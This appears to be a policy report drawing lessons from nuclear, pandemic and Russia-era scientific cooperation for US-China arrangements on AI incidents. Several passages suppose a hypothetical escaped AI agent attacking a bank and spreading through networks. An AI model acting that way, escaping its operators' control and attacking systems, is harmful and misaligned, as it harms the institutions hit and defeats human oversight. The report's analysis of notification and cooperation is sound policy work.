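The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Five months later, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early notification and another on assistance. The first requires a state to report at once any accident whose radiation has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state must give the time, the place, what happened and what escaped, directly or through the IAEA.

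This was quick for diplomacy, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. But the state that has the accident also judges whether it has to report it. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked its members where it came from, and none admitted to an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source. The radiation was too weak to harm anyone in western Europe, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report it.

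Even so, neighbours can measure radiation for themselves. After the alarms in Sweden, Soviet silence could no longer hide the Chernobyl accident, and measurements of the radioactive cloud in 2017 indicated a source in the Urals, whatever Moscow said. An escaped AI agent may leave evidence only in the records of the company that ran it and the victim it attacked. An AI notification agreement would therefore depend more on honest reporting than the nuclear one does.

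Scientists helped to explain Chernobyl, but their first account was incomplete. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov spoke to experts in Vienna for five hours. The delegation impressed them with its frankness but put most of the blame on the reactor's operators. The Soviet Union was still running other reactors of the same type, so its officials had a strong reason to blame the operators rather than the design. In 1992 an IAEA advisory group revised its own earlier report to give more weight to the design, including control rods that could briefly increase the power when the operators lowered them.

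The companies and agencies that run nuclear plants had seen that one accident could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. In May 1989, they met in Moscow to found their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators on both sides of the Cold War joined. In a WANO peer review, engineers from other plants spend a few weeks watching the staff work, interviewing them and comparing what they see with the best practice elsewhere. They then give the operator a confidential report. Because it does not go to the public or the regulator, staff can admit mistakes more freely, but outsiders can't tell whether the plant has fixed them.

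Soviet-designed reactors have had no comparable accident since Chernobyl, and WANO's reviews may be part of the reason. Governments also paid for expensive safety improvements, and the European Union made several eastern countries promise to close their most dangerous reactors as a condition of joining. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the reviews focused mainly on how people ran a plant and much less on whether its design could survive something like a large tsunami. WANO broadened them afterwards.

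The most useful part of this history for AI may be that competing companies let each other's engineers into their plants. A similar arrangement between American and Chinese AI companies would be harder, because a visitor who sees how a laboratory contains its models may also learn how it trains them. This risk is smaller for nuclear operators, which rarely compete for the same customers and mostly use old reactor designs.

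### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear plant, Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine, in the first weeks of their 2022 invasion. Russian and Ukrainian engineers had worked in the same industry for decades, running reactors of the same Soviet design. Few rivals have had closer technical ties, but those ties did not stop Russia from attacking the plant.

IAEA experts have lived at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022. Its six reactors are shut down, but the plant still needs electricity to pump the water that cools their fuel. At 05:28 on 25 November 2026, it lost all outside power for the 28th time in the war when its last remaining line went down, reportedly because of military activity. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), four of the 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically,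 and the staff later switched off two of them, along with the heating, to save diesel. They also stopped the pumps that cool the reactors, planning to restart them from time to time as the water warmed up. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days.

The agency then negotiated a ceasefire around the line with both governments, its ninth there, which began at 6 a.m. on 5 December. Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) quotes the head of Russia's state nuclear corporation as saying its operators were "working together with Ukrainian specialists" on the repair. An IAEA team went to watch, and Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that the crucial repairs were finished that day.

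This is the clearest case so far of a technical body helping two enemies hold back during a war. Neither army had to trust the other, because each knew that observers would report whether the repair crews were really repairing, and both had done the same thing before. At the seventh ceasefire, in September, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that both sides had "engaged constructively" (World Nuclear News, *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). Russia and Ukraine have also exchanged prisoners with the help of other countries, so they might have agreed on some of these pauses without the IAEA, but a mediator who knew nothing about power lines could not have checked the repairs.

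The restraint was very narrow. Soldiers stopped shooting around a few kilometres of cable for long enough to mend it, and were then free to start again. Since 2022 Grossi has asked for the whole plant to be protected, and Russia has refused to leave it. The main power line has been out of service since 24 March 2026. Crews repaired it after months of talks but could not switch it on because a substation 100 kilometres away was damaged, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026). In late November the experts stationed at Ukraine's nuclear plants reported drone alerts at every plant, including 91 at Chernobyl.

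The agency also hasn't settled who is responsible for attacks on the plant. When a drone hit the turbine hall of the sixth reactor, Russia and a Ukrainian military unit gave conflicting accounts. Inspectors confirmed the damage but did not say whose drone it was, according to *На Запорізькій АЕС запрацювало дев'яте локальне перемир'я для ремонту електромережі* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site h.ua. They may not have known, and they could have lost their access by naming a culprit. In the bank example, neutral observers might likewise confirm that an agent had caused the damage without saying whether anyone had sent it, which is what Beijing would most need to know.

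The ceasefires have also depended on having plenty of time. The ninth took ten days to arrange, and the plant had gone 18 days without outside power before crews reconnected it in early September. The staff could wait because the reactors had been shut down for years and their fuel gave off much less heat than it once had. Officials dealing with the attack on the bank would have only until morning. That would be too little time to negotiate terms for observers, so the two governments would have to agree on them beforehand. A payment system that could run on backups for ten days would give officials some of the time that the staff at Zaporizhzhia had.

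## What did scientists' networks achieve in the first weeks of COVID-19?

Flu laboratories settled most of their terms long ago, so they rarely have to negotiate them during an emergency, as the IAEA had to at Zaporizhzhia. In 1952, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, set up a worldwide system for tracking influenza. WHO now lists seven leading laboratories in the system, in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

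### How the flu system works

Flu viruses change so fast that a vaccine that worked last winter may fail this winter. To keep up, national influenza centres in more than 100 countries collect patient samples and identify the viruses in them. They send a selection to the leading laboratories, called collaborating centres, and often share genetic sequences too. PAHO's *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres* tells national centres to choose samples from the previous four to eight weeks and to give priority to viruses they cannot identify and to unusual outbreaks.

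A collaborating centre sequences the virus's genes and tests whether antibodies against older strains, usually taken from ferrets, still block it. If they don't, the vaccine probably needs updating. Experts from the centres meet twice a year to recommend strains for the next vaccine, and the centres supply viruses for manufacturers to make it from. In return, the national centres get test materials and an analysis of what is spreading. Hay and McCauley (2018), in *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*, note that the network shared viruses for this purpose from the outset. A country that sends in its viruses is more likely to get a vaccine that works for its own people. This gives it a reason to take part even if it distrusts the other members, which is close to what Mitrany had in mind.

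The system worked well when a new virus appeared in 2013. On 31 March China told the WHO that H7N9, a bird flu never before found in humans, had infected three people. Chinese scientists put the genetic sequences in an international database the same day. Within days, American researchers were using them to make a candidate vaccine virus. The Chinese also shipped live virus, which reached the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 11 April. Foreign experts joined a mission to the affected areas later that month.

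China found it easier to be open about H7N9 because the virus rarely spread from person to person. The openness also didn't last. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that China had withheld H7N9 samples from American laboratories for more than a year, while the two governments fell out over trade. The virus and the system for sharing flu samples were the same as in 2013, so a procedure alone was not enough to keep the samples moving.

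### From the first alert to the joint mission

The flu system's arrangements for sharing viruses covered only influenza, so they did not apply to COVID-19. But the binding International Health Regulations required China to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency.

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent samples from patients with a strange pneumonia to commercial laboratories. By 27 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), one company had assembled most of the genome of a new virus resembling SARS, which had killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. On 30 December the city's health authorities sent hospitals two urgent notices about the pneumonia, and both leaked within minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes how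 WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak the next day from ProMED, an online disease-alert bulletin, which had posted a machine translation of a Chinese news report. George Gao, who ran China's CDC, heard about it in much the same way. "Everyone saw it on the internet," he later said, according to Deccan Herald's reconstruction of these weeks. Wuhan's hospitals should have reported the cases to his agency but had not.

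Gao's foreign friends got in touch at once. In an account reproduced in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *If anything happens to me, this is what you need to know* (2023), Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, says he texted Gao on New Year's Eve and Gao rang back to say that it was not SARS. On 3 January Farrar passed this on to two senior colleagues, adding that there was nothing for Wellcome to do at the moment. The same day, Gao spoke to Robert Redfield, director of the US CDC and another old friend. RealClearPolicy's *The Plague Year* (2020) reports that when Redfield pressed him, Gao said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people.

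Gao may have believed this. Officials in Wuhan were testing only people with a link to one market, so everyone who tested positive had been there, and the market looked like the only source. As in the Sverdlovsk case, though, a respected scientist had passed on a misleading reassurance. Farrar would probably have worried more if a stranger had told him the same thing.

Also on 3 January, China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission, and to hand over or destroy their samples. A commission official confirmed the destruction in May 2020 and said the reason was biosafety, according to the Washington Examiner's *China admits to destroying early virus samples sought by Pompeo* (2020). Three government laboratories had decoded the genome by 5 January, but none released it.

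Gao and Redfield spoke again on 8 January. Deccan Herald, citing two people who had heard Redfield's account, reports that this time Gao became emotional and said that the virus had infected medical workers and was spreading between people. Neither man warned the public. China's official timeline says only that the two men discussed "technological exchanges and cooperation". Chik reports in *China CDC chief defends early outbreak action* that Gao has since insisted he never denied human-to-human transmission.

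Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had also decoded the genome. He had worked since 2012 with Edward Holmes, a British-born virologist at the University of Sydney. *The discovery, origins and evolution of SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (Holmes, 2021) describes their team's study of 408 pneumonia patients at Wuhan Central Hospital, which ended two years before the outbreak. Zhang's laboratory received material from the same hospital on 3 January. His team had the sequence 40 hours later, on 5 January, and he wrote to the health ministry that day, saying that the virus was probably respiratory and that people should take precautions.

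Officials told Zhang not to publish. He and Holmes decided that the ban did not stop them from submitting a paper, and sent one to *Nature* on 7 January. Farrar heard that Chinese scientists had papers on the way and complained on Twitter on 10 January that "something is very wrong". Holmes saw the message and rang Farrar. On 11 January Holmes called Zhang and urged him to release the genome. Zhang agreed, and Holmes posted it on an open website for virologists. The government laboratories published their own sequences within about a day.

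Shanghai's health authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for unspecified "rectification" on 12 January. This looked like punishment for publishing the genome, but ABC News' *Toxic*, a later investigation by the Associated Press, dates the order to as early as 6 January, the day after he warned the ministry. If that is correct, Zhang had already lost his laboratory when he published, and he was punished for something else.

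On 4 January, Redfield offered to send American experts, and he and Alex Azar, the US health secretary, repeated the offer in a formal letter on 6 January. No American team went. China publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and sealed off Wuhan three days later. Two Americans took part in a joint WHO-China mission from 16 to 24 February, by which time China had reported more than 75,000 cases. China's foreign ministry set the terms of the visit and left Gao off the schedule. ABC News reports that most of the delegation could not go to Wuhan, and that those who went saw neither the market nor the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that some people suspected of leaking the virus.

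### What the personal ties delivered

| Information | When someone in China had it | When outsiders got it | How it reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan has an unusual pneumonia | By 27 December | 31 December | A leaked notice and ProMED |
| The full genome | By 2 January | 11 January | Zhang and Holmes |
| The virus spreads between people | Doctors suspected it by 27 December | 8 January in private, 20 January in public | Gao's call to Redfield, then a Chinese announcement |
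| Samples from the first patients | Late December | Apparently not by late April | None |

The release of the genome is the best evidence so far that routine technical work can help in an emergency. Years of collecting viruses with Holmes had given Zhang contacts in the right hospital and a foreign partner and friend he trusted enough to listen to when publishing was dangerous. Other laboratories didn't have to trust either man, because they could compare the sequence with viruses from their own patients. Scientists in Bangkok, for example, had already found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan and had been waiting for a Chinese sequence to compare it with.

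Laboratories abroad used the genome quickly. The WHO published a German test protocol on 13 January, the same day the American company Moderna settled the design of the vaccine that it first gave to a volunteer on 16 March. The CDC posted its own test protocol on 24 January, but a fault in the test kits it sent out held up American testing for much of February, a longer delay than the time Zhang had saved.

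How much time he saved is uncertain. The government laboratories published so soon after him that they may have been about to do so anyway, in which case he saved a day or so. But they had held the genome back for more than a week and published only after he did, so he may have saved much more.

Personal ties did much less to reveal how the virus spread. If Redfield's account is right, Gao's admission on 8 January reached Washington twelve days before the public announcement, but Gao couldn't repeat it openly and sent no data that others could check. Nor could foreign scientists use personal ties to get samples out of China, because the commission controlled access to them. Laboratories abroad soon grew the virus from their own patients, as the CDC had done by early February, so the lack of Chinese samples did less harm to work on tests and vaccines. But viruses from later patients are a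 poor substitute for the earliest ones for tracing the disease's origin.

The most important tie was within China. Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his part in fighting SARS, went to Wuhan on 18 January at the health commission's request. According to Deccan Herald, former students told him that the situation was far worse than the public knew, and a local official eventually admitted that 15 medical workers had probably caught the virus. Zhong briefed the prime minister on 20 January. His standing with the leadership, like Velikhov's in Moscow, let him convey what lower-ranking experts had been unable to.

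### Would more Americans in Beijing have changed the outcome?

The United States had far fewer health experts in China when the outbreak began than it once had. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, reports that the US CDC's staff there fell from 47, including eight Americans, to 14, including three Americans. He dates the higher figure to March 2019, while a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, dates it to the start of Donald Trump's first presidency in January 2017. Two other American agencies that supported science and health work closed their Beijing offices in 2018 and 2019.

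These cuts reduced the programme that trained people to detect outbreaks from four Americans and ten Chinese to no Americans and five Chinese. Money that Congress had approved after the 2014 Ebola epidemic ran out in 2019, and the White House did not ask for more. Linda Quick, an American who trained outbreak investigators inside China's CDC, left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end. Some of the other cuts had nothing to do with new diseases, including the largest, which ended an HIV programme with 11 employees.

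Bao-Ping Zhu, who held the same post from 2007 to 2011, told Reuters that governments "could have moved much faster" if someone had still been there. Thomas Frieden, a former head of the US CDC, said more cautiously that the United States might have known more. Scott McNabb, who worked at the agency for 20 years, doubted it because the Chinese authorities were suppressing the information. Dawn's *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak* includes all three views. The US CDC, which had an obvious interest in defending the cut, also said it had made no difference.

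Quick probably could not have raised the alarm before 30 December, because she would have been working in Gao's agency and Gao himself didn't know. An American adviser, George Conway, held the post in 2013, and China still took 40 days to make an announcement after the first known H7N9 patient fell ill. In 2019 it took about 30 days at most, counting from 1 December, when doctors in Wuhan said the first symptoms appeared. The comparison is rough because there were only a few H7N9 patients, and they lived in different cities.

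Quick might have learned more in early January. But the Americans still in China had good contacts too, and an embassy cable dated 7 January 2020 shows what happened when they used them. The cable, which appears in Judicial Watch's *PRC Response to Pneumonia Cases Shows Increased Transparency Over Past Outbreaks* (2022), includes eyewitness descriptions of the market, guarded by about 100 police, and of the main infectious disease hospital. The embassy praised China for being more open than it was over SARS, but complained that nobody would supply basic data such as when patients fell ill. Some contacts told the Americans that they had instructions not to discuss the outbreak.

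A colleague in the building might still have told Quick about the sick medical workers, which could have given Washington the news up to about a week before Gao's call of 8 January. But Washington did little in response to the call. It began screening passengers from Wuhan at three airports on 17 January, Azar first briefed Trump on the outbreak on 18 January, and Trump restricted entry from China on 31 January. Steady reports from an expert in China might have been harder to ignore than one telephone call. On this evidence, though, more American staff would probably have informed Washington a few days earlier without changing its response much.

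Foreign staff would have had even less effect on China's response. One early study, cited by Deccan Herald, estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases if it had acted a week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. These figures estimate the benefit of earlier action, not of another warning. Chinese officials already had warnings from their own doctors and laboratories. Even the national health commission lacked the political weight to overrule Wuhan's leaders, so an American trainer could hardly have done so.

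### Rules for sharing pathogens

Governments have since tried to make sharing less dependent on goodwill. They had a precedent in the system for sharing flu viruses. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending its bird flu viruses abroad, objecting that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under a 2011 settlement, companies that use the system's viruses must provide something in return, such as money or a share of their vaccines.

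The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 would extend this bargain to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex, which they had to agree on before the agreement could open for signature. In later negotiations, many developing countries wanted binding contracts with the companies that use their samples and sequences, while several richer countries worried that too many conditions would slow research.

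Such a bargain could help with a country like Indonesia, which wanted fair terms. It would probably have done little in January 2020, because nobody in Beijing or Wuhan seems to have been withholding information to get vaccines. China already had a legal duty to report, and the WHO could not enforce it. The new agreement gives the WHO no power to inspect a country or overrule its government. It also won't bind the United States, which stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025 and left the WHO a year later.

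## Which scientific ties with Russia survived the 2022 invasion of Ukraine?

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western governments and laboratories had to decide quickly whether to keep working with Russian scientists. Most of their joint nuclear programmes with Russia had already ended, but they still shared a space station, a particle accelerator, a Mars mission and many smaller projects. The invasion is a good test of realist and functionalist theories because it affected every project at once and only some survived.

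### What stopped and what carried on

| Work with Russia | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and Skoltech | MIT gave notice on 25 February 2022 | Ended |
| ExoMars rover | Europe suspended the work in March 2022 and ended it in July | Ended; Europe turned to NASA for a 2028 launch |
| German and American government research links | Germany suspended them in early 2022; the White House began winding them down that June | No general restart |
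| Arctic Council projects | The seven other members stopped work with Russia in March 2022 | Partly resumed, with online meetings since 2024 |
| CERN and Russian institutes | Their agreement expired on 30 November 2024 | Ended |
| CERN and the Dubna institute | CERN restricted the work in March 2022 | Continues under the restrictions |
| International Space Station | Continued | Due to continue until 2030 |
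| ITER fusion reactor | Continued | Russia is still a full member |

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the fastest to cut ties. It had helped found Skoltech, a graduate university in Moscow, in 2011. Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022) reports that MIT sent notice of termination one day after the invasion, while nine joint projects were running. MIT had already been scaling down the partnership for years. Science|Business reports that this began after two FBI agents publicly warned that the Russian partners wanted access to sensitive technology.

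CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took 33 months to end its cooperation with Russia. Its council of government representatives suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 but let a five-year cooperation agreement run until it expired. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the war. The final break affected fewer than 500 according to Dawn in September 2024, and fewer than 350 according to Keystone-SDA's *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) two months later. It applied to institutes rather than nationalities, so Russians with jobs elsewhere could stay (CERN, 2023). Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that colleagues spent two and a half years helping people find such jobs, and that about 90 people found one.

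Several hundred of the original 1,000 belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN, which the council kept. The institute's scientists can finish existing work but cannot start new joint projects or bring in new people. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, objects that the institute collaborates with at least 78 Russian organisations sanctioned for supplying the military. Russia provides nearly 80 percent of the institute's budget.

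Cooperation with Russia has grown closer again on the International Space Station and on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. In July 2026 Jared Isaacman became the first head of NASA in eight years to visit the Russian launch site at Baikonur, where an American and two Russians took off together, according to Associated Press' *US-Russian crew blast off for 8-month stint on the International Space Station* (2026). The head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, said the two sides had agreed to run the station together until 2030, though they signed nothing (Звезда, *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года*, 2026). ITER went further in June 2026 by signing a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre, on joint research and the training of young scientists (ITER, 2026).

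### The leak on Soyuz MS-22

The space station also had an emergency in the first year of the war. In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos had agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that someone aboard could always run each side's equipment, even if one side's spacecraft were grounded. Under this agreement the American astronaut Frank Rubio flew up in September on Soyuz MS-22, a Russian capsule, with the cosmonauts Sergey Prokopyev and Dmitri Petelin. The capsule stayed docked as their lifeboat.

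On 14 December ground teams saw coolant pouring from the back of the Soyuz capsule. Without cooling, the heat and humidity produced by three people inside might harm them and damage the computers during the descent. Roscosmos led the investigation, and its crew inspected the leak with a European robotic arm. Russia had threatened to stop using the arm five months earlier, when the European Space Agency (ESA) ended the Mars mission. By 30 December, according to AmericaSpace's *NASA, Roscosmos Revise ISS Crew Schedule, Following Soyuz Leak* (2023), NASA and Roscosmos were reviewing the options together, and NASA had asked the American company SpaceX whether its Dragon capsule could carry extra people.

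NASA and Roscosmos announced a plan at a joint briefing on 11 January 2023. According to NASA's *International Space Station Operations, Soyuz Status Update* (2023), Roscosmos would send up an empty replacement, Soyuz MS-23, and the three men would stay for several more months and return in it. Engineers thought that if the crew had to leave before it arrived, the damaged capsule could probably carry two people but not three. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA and Roscosmos Implement More Soyuz MS-22 Contingency Plans* describes how a standing committee of all the station's partners, including Russia, agreed to move Rubio's seat liner, which is moulded to his body, into the SpaceX Dragon. The crew was due to move it on 17 and 18 January. In an emergency, Rubio would then have returned in the Dragon and the two cosmonauts in the Soyuz.

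The replacement docked in late February, delayed a few days because a Russian cargo ship had sprung a similar leak. The damaged capsule landed empty in March, and the three men came home in September 2023 after 371 days in space.

The agencies never had to agree on the cause of the leak, because the crew needed another capsule regardless. Roscosmos blamed a tiny meteoroid, and its official Sergei Krikalev called it "an extremely unlikely hit", according to The Space Review. After the second leak, Seradata wrote in *Soyuz MS-23 to replace leak-damaged Soyuz MS-22 for crew return* that a manufacturing fault was more likely. In the bank example, by contrast, the right response would depend on the cause.

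This is good evidence that routine work can leave behind people, procedures and a committee that still function during a political rupture. It is weaker evidence about trust, because both countries had crew members in danger and neither suspected the other of causing the leak. In 2018, after astronauts found a small hole in another Soyuz at the same station, Russian media carried claims that an American had drilled it, which NASA rejected. Years of living and training together had not prevented the accusation, although the joint flights continued.

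### Why some work survived

Neither public visibility nor military relevance does much to explain which projects survived. The space station, the most famous of them, continued, but Western researchers stopped studying permafrost in Siberia, where few people would have noticed if they had carried on. The station and ITER both survived even though companies under Roscosmos make long-range missiles and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that runs Russia's part of ITER, has helped to run the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) complains that Western governments treat such projects as though they had nothing to do with the war. CERN ended its cooperation with the Russian institutes, although particle physics has much less to do with weapons.

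The most useful comparison is between two of ESA's projects with the Russian space agency, Roscosmos. At a meeting in March 2022, ESA's council unanimously suspended joint work on ExoMars, a mission to put a European rover on Mars. ESA's *ExoMars suspended* (2022) also reports that the space station "continues to operate nominally". Both projects involved the same Russian agency during the same war, so the general state of relations cannot explain the difference.

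Dependence on each other's hardware seems to protect cooperation best when stopping would cause immediate harm. ESA's ExoMars rover needed a Russian rocket for its planned September 2022 launch and a Russian platform for its landing, yet ESA accepted a delay of about six years to replace both. The rover could be stored in the meantime, but the International Space Station had people on board. Russian engines keep the station in orbit and American solar panels provide much of its power, so either side would have endangered its own crew and a working station by walking out.

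CERN could end its ties with Russia more cheaply. According to Physics Today, the laboratory had to replace Russian contributions worth 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, plus 50 million for upgrades over a longer period. These are modest sums for a laboratory that spends more than a billion francs a year.

Treaties helped only when they made it hard to stop cooperating. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that ITER's rules do not allow members to expel anyone. A member that leaves also still owes its share of the construction cost, so Russia would have been paying for a reactor it couldn't use. Russia still has test equipment to deliver by the end of 2029. The space station's treaty, by contrast, lets any partner leave with a year's notice. The eight Arctic states signed a binding agreement in 2017 to help each other's scientists reach research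 sites, but most Western fieldwork in Russia stopped anyway. That agreement involved no shared machine and set no penalty for letting the work lapse.

The best explanation for how quickly ties were cut is who had the authority to cut them. MIT's president only had to consult senior colleagues. CERN's member governments had to agree on a policy, and heise online's *CERN* reports that their decision was not unanimous. No single government could end ITER. The European Commission could suspend Russian public bodies from its research programmes, but in most countries nobody stopped individual scientists from writing papers with Russian colleagues.

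Personal trust explains much less. CERN had worked with Russian institutes since 1967, and physicists from both sides had spent decades building detectors together. They found jobs for 90 colleagues but could not save the agreement, because government representatives made that decision. MIT ended its partnership "with deep regret". Trust may still have helped engineers deal with the Soyuz leak faster, but this is hard to test because nobody measured trust before the war. The ranking of these explanations is also uncertain, because there are so few projects and several causes affected each one.

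Scientists disagree about whether cutting ties was wise. Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024), in *A Science4Peace initiative*, argue that physicists should keep cooperating through CERN and Dubna for the sake of peace. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) quotes a Russian scientist's complaint that sanctions have produced "frustration and a distance" between colleagues. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific exchange with Moscow, told Physics Today that the relationships will resume once the war ends, but that this war, unlike the Cold War, is hot. ITER reports that Valery Falkov, Russia's science minister, called the project "a unique space of trust" when he visited in July 2026. But there is no sign that contact through ITER or the space station has led Russia to hold back in Ukraine.

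### Joint papers

Researchers can measure the smaller ties by counting papers with authors in more than one country. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Yang Ding, 2026) followed scholars who stayed in Russia. Western and northern Europe's share of their international collaborations fell from 40.7 percent in 2013 to 35.0 percent in 2021 and 30.0 percent in 2023. The decline averaged about 0.7 percentage points a year before the invasion and 2.5 a year after it. The share for East and Southeast Asia, mainly China, rose from 5.5 percent in 2013 to 12.6 percent in 2023.

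Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, doubt that foreign scientists abandoned Russia. They found that Russian researchers published 6,265 papers in indexed journals in January 2022 and only 3,282 in January 2024, but the share with a foreign co-author stayed at around 40 percent. At that rate, joint papers would have fallen from about 2,500 to 1,300 just because Russians were publishing less. They attribute the decline mainly to domestic causes such as repression and the loss of leading researchers. The mix of partners can still change when the overall share is steady, and figures they cite from the data company Clarivate show the American share of Russian research falling from 10.1 to 6.7 percent and the German share from 10 to 5.4 percent.

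Large projects slowed the decline. Hladchenko (2026), in *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states*, compares the number of joint papers with the number expected if countries chose partners in proportion to their output. In 2024 the 13 newer EU members still wrote papers with Russia and at least one other country 2.5 times as often as expected. The changes varied by field. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) estimates that, for nine of the older members, Russia's share of multilateral papers fell from 16.9 to 14.8 percent in physics and astronomy between 2021 and 2024, but rose from 4.2 to 4.7 percent in medicine.

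These counts are a poor guide to which scientists would still talk to each other in a crisis. A paper may appear years after its authors last spoke, and some physics papers have thousands of authors. CERN's teams stopped printing the names of Russian institutes in 2023, while scientists from those institutes were still working on the teams, so some of the fall in physics may be a change in labelling. In-person meetings seem to have fallen more than papers. Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) counted 1,023 Russian conference papers in 2022, already a steep fall, and only 106 in 2023 by the time the article was written. Visa and payment problems kept Russian researchers away, and their universities had less reason to send them because a new funding programme rewarded only journal articles.

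### Work without shared hardware

Most proposed AI cooperation resembles the MIT partnership more than the space station. American and Chinese teams could test separate models in their own buildings and compare results by email. If relations broke down, either government or a company's lawyers could stop this in a day without breaking anything, so the work would be most likely to end just when its advocates hoped to use it. It would also be easy to restart, and individual researchers might keep writing papers together in the meantime if their governments let them.

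A written agreement could slow the breaking of ties. Under CERN's agreement with Russia, scientists kept working together for 33 months after the invasion, far longer than most crises last, but only because CERN's member governments chose to let the agreement run. An agreement on AI testing could likewise have a fixed term and require either side to give notice before leaving.

The two countries could also build something whose loss would immediately hurt both, such as a shared feed of warnings about escaped AI agents. If one government cut it off, its own banks would be less safe the next morning. But each side could threaten to withhold warnings, much as Russia threatened to stop using the European arm, and neither would want to depend on a rival for its security. The feed would probably work best in emergencies like the Soyuz leak, when both sides need the same thing whatever the cause.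 If an agent were spreading through American and Chinese networks at the same time, engineers in both countries would want to stop it even before they knew who had released it.

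## What contacts on AI safety do the United States and China have?

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China lapsed after one meeting in 2024. This disrupted no systems, as is usual when joint work involves no shared hardware. Private experts from the two countries kept meeting, usually more than once a year.

### The official talks

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks at a summit in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American side. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised China's misuse of the technology, while the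 Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never met again for a second round. Chhabra left the government when Biden did and later joined the AI company Anthropic.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement in its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks may have helped, but the United States, Britain and France had already made much the same commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it shortly before the Geneva meeting. Neither government gave up much by making the statement, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make the decision,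 and neither can inspect the other's systems.

Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao thinks the two governments could build on it. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, he calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides go through deployment and decision-making step by step, identify the risks at each step, and agree on red lines.

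The United States and China held no formal talks on AI risks for more than a year after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan that October, both sides said they would cooperate on AI, but they did not agree to start a dialogue between their governments until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to have a wider agenda, and had proposed before the visit that the two countries compete to be safer. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

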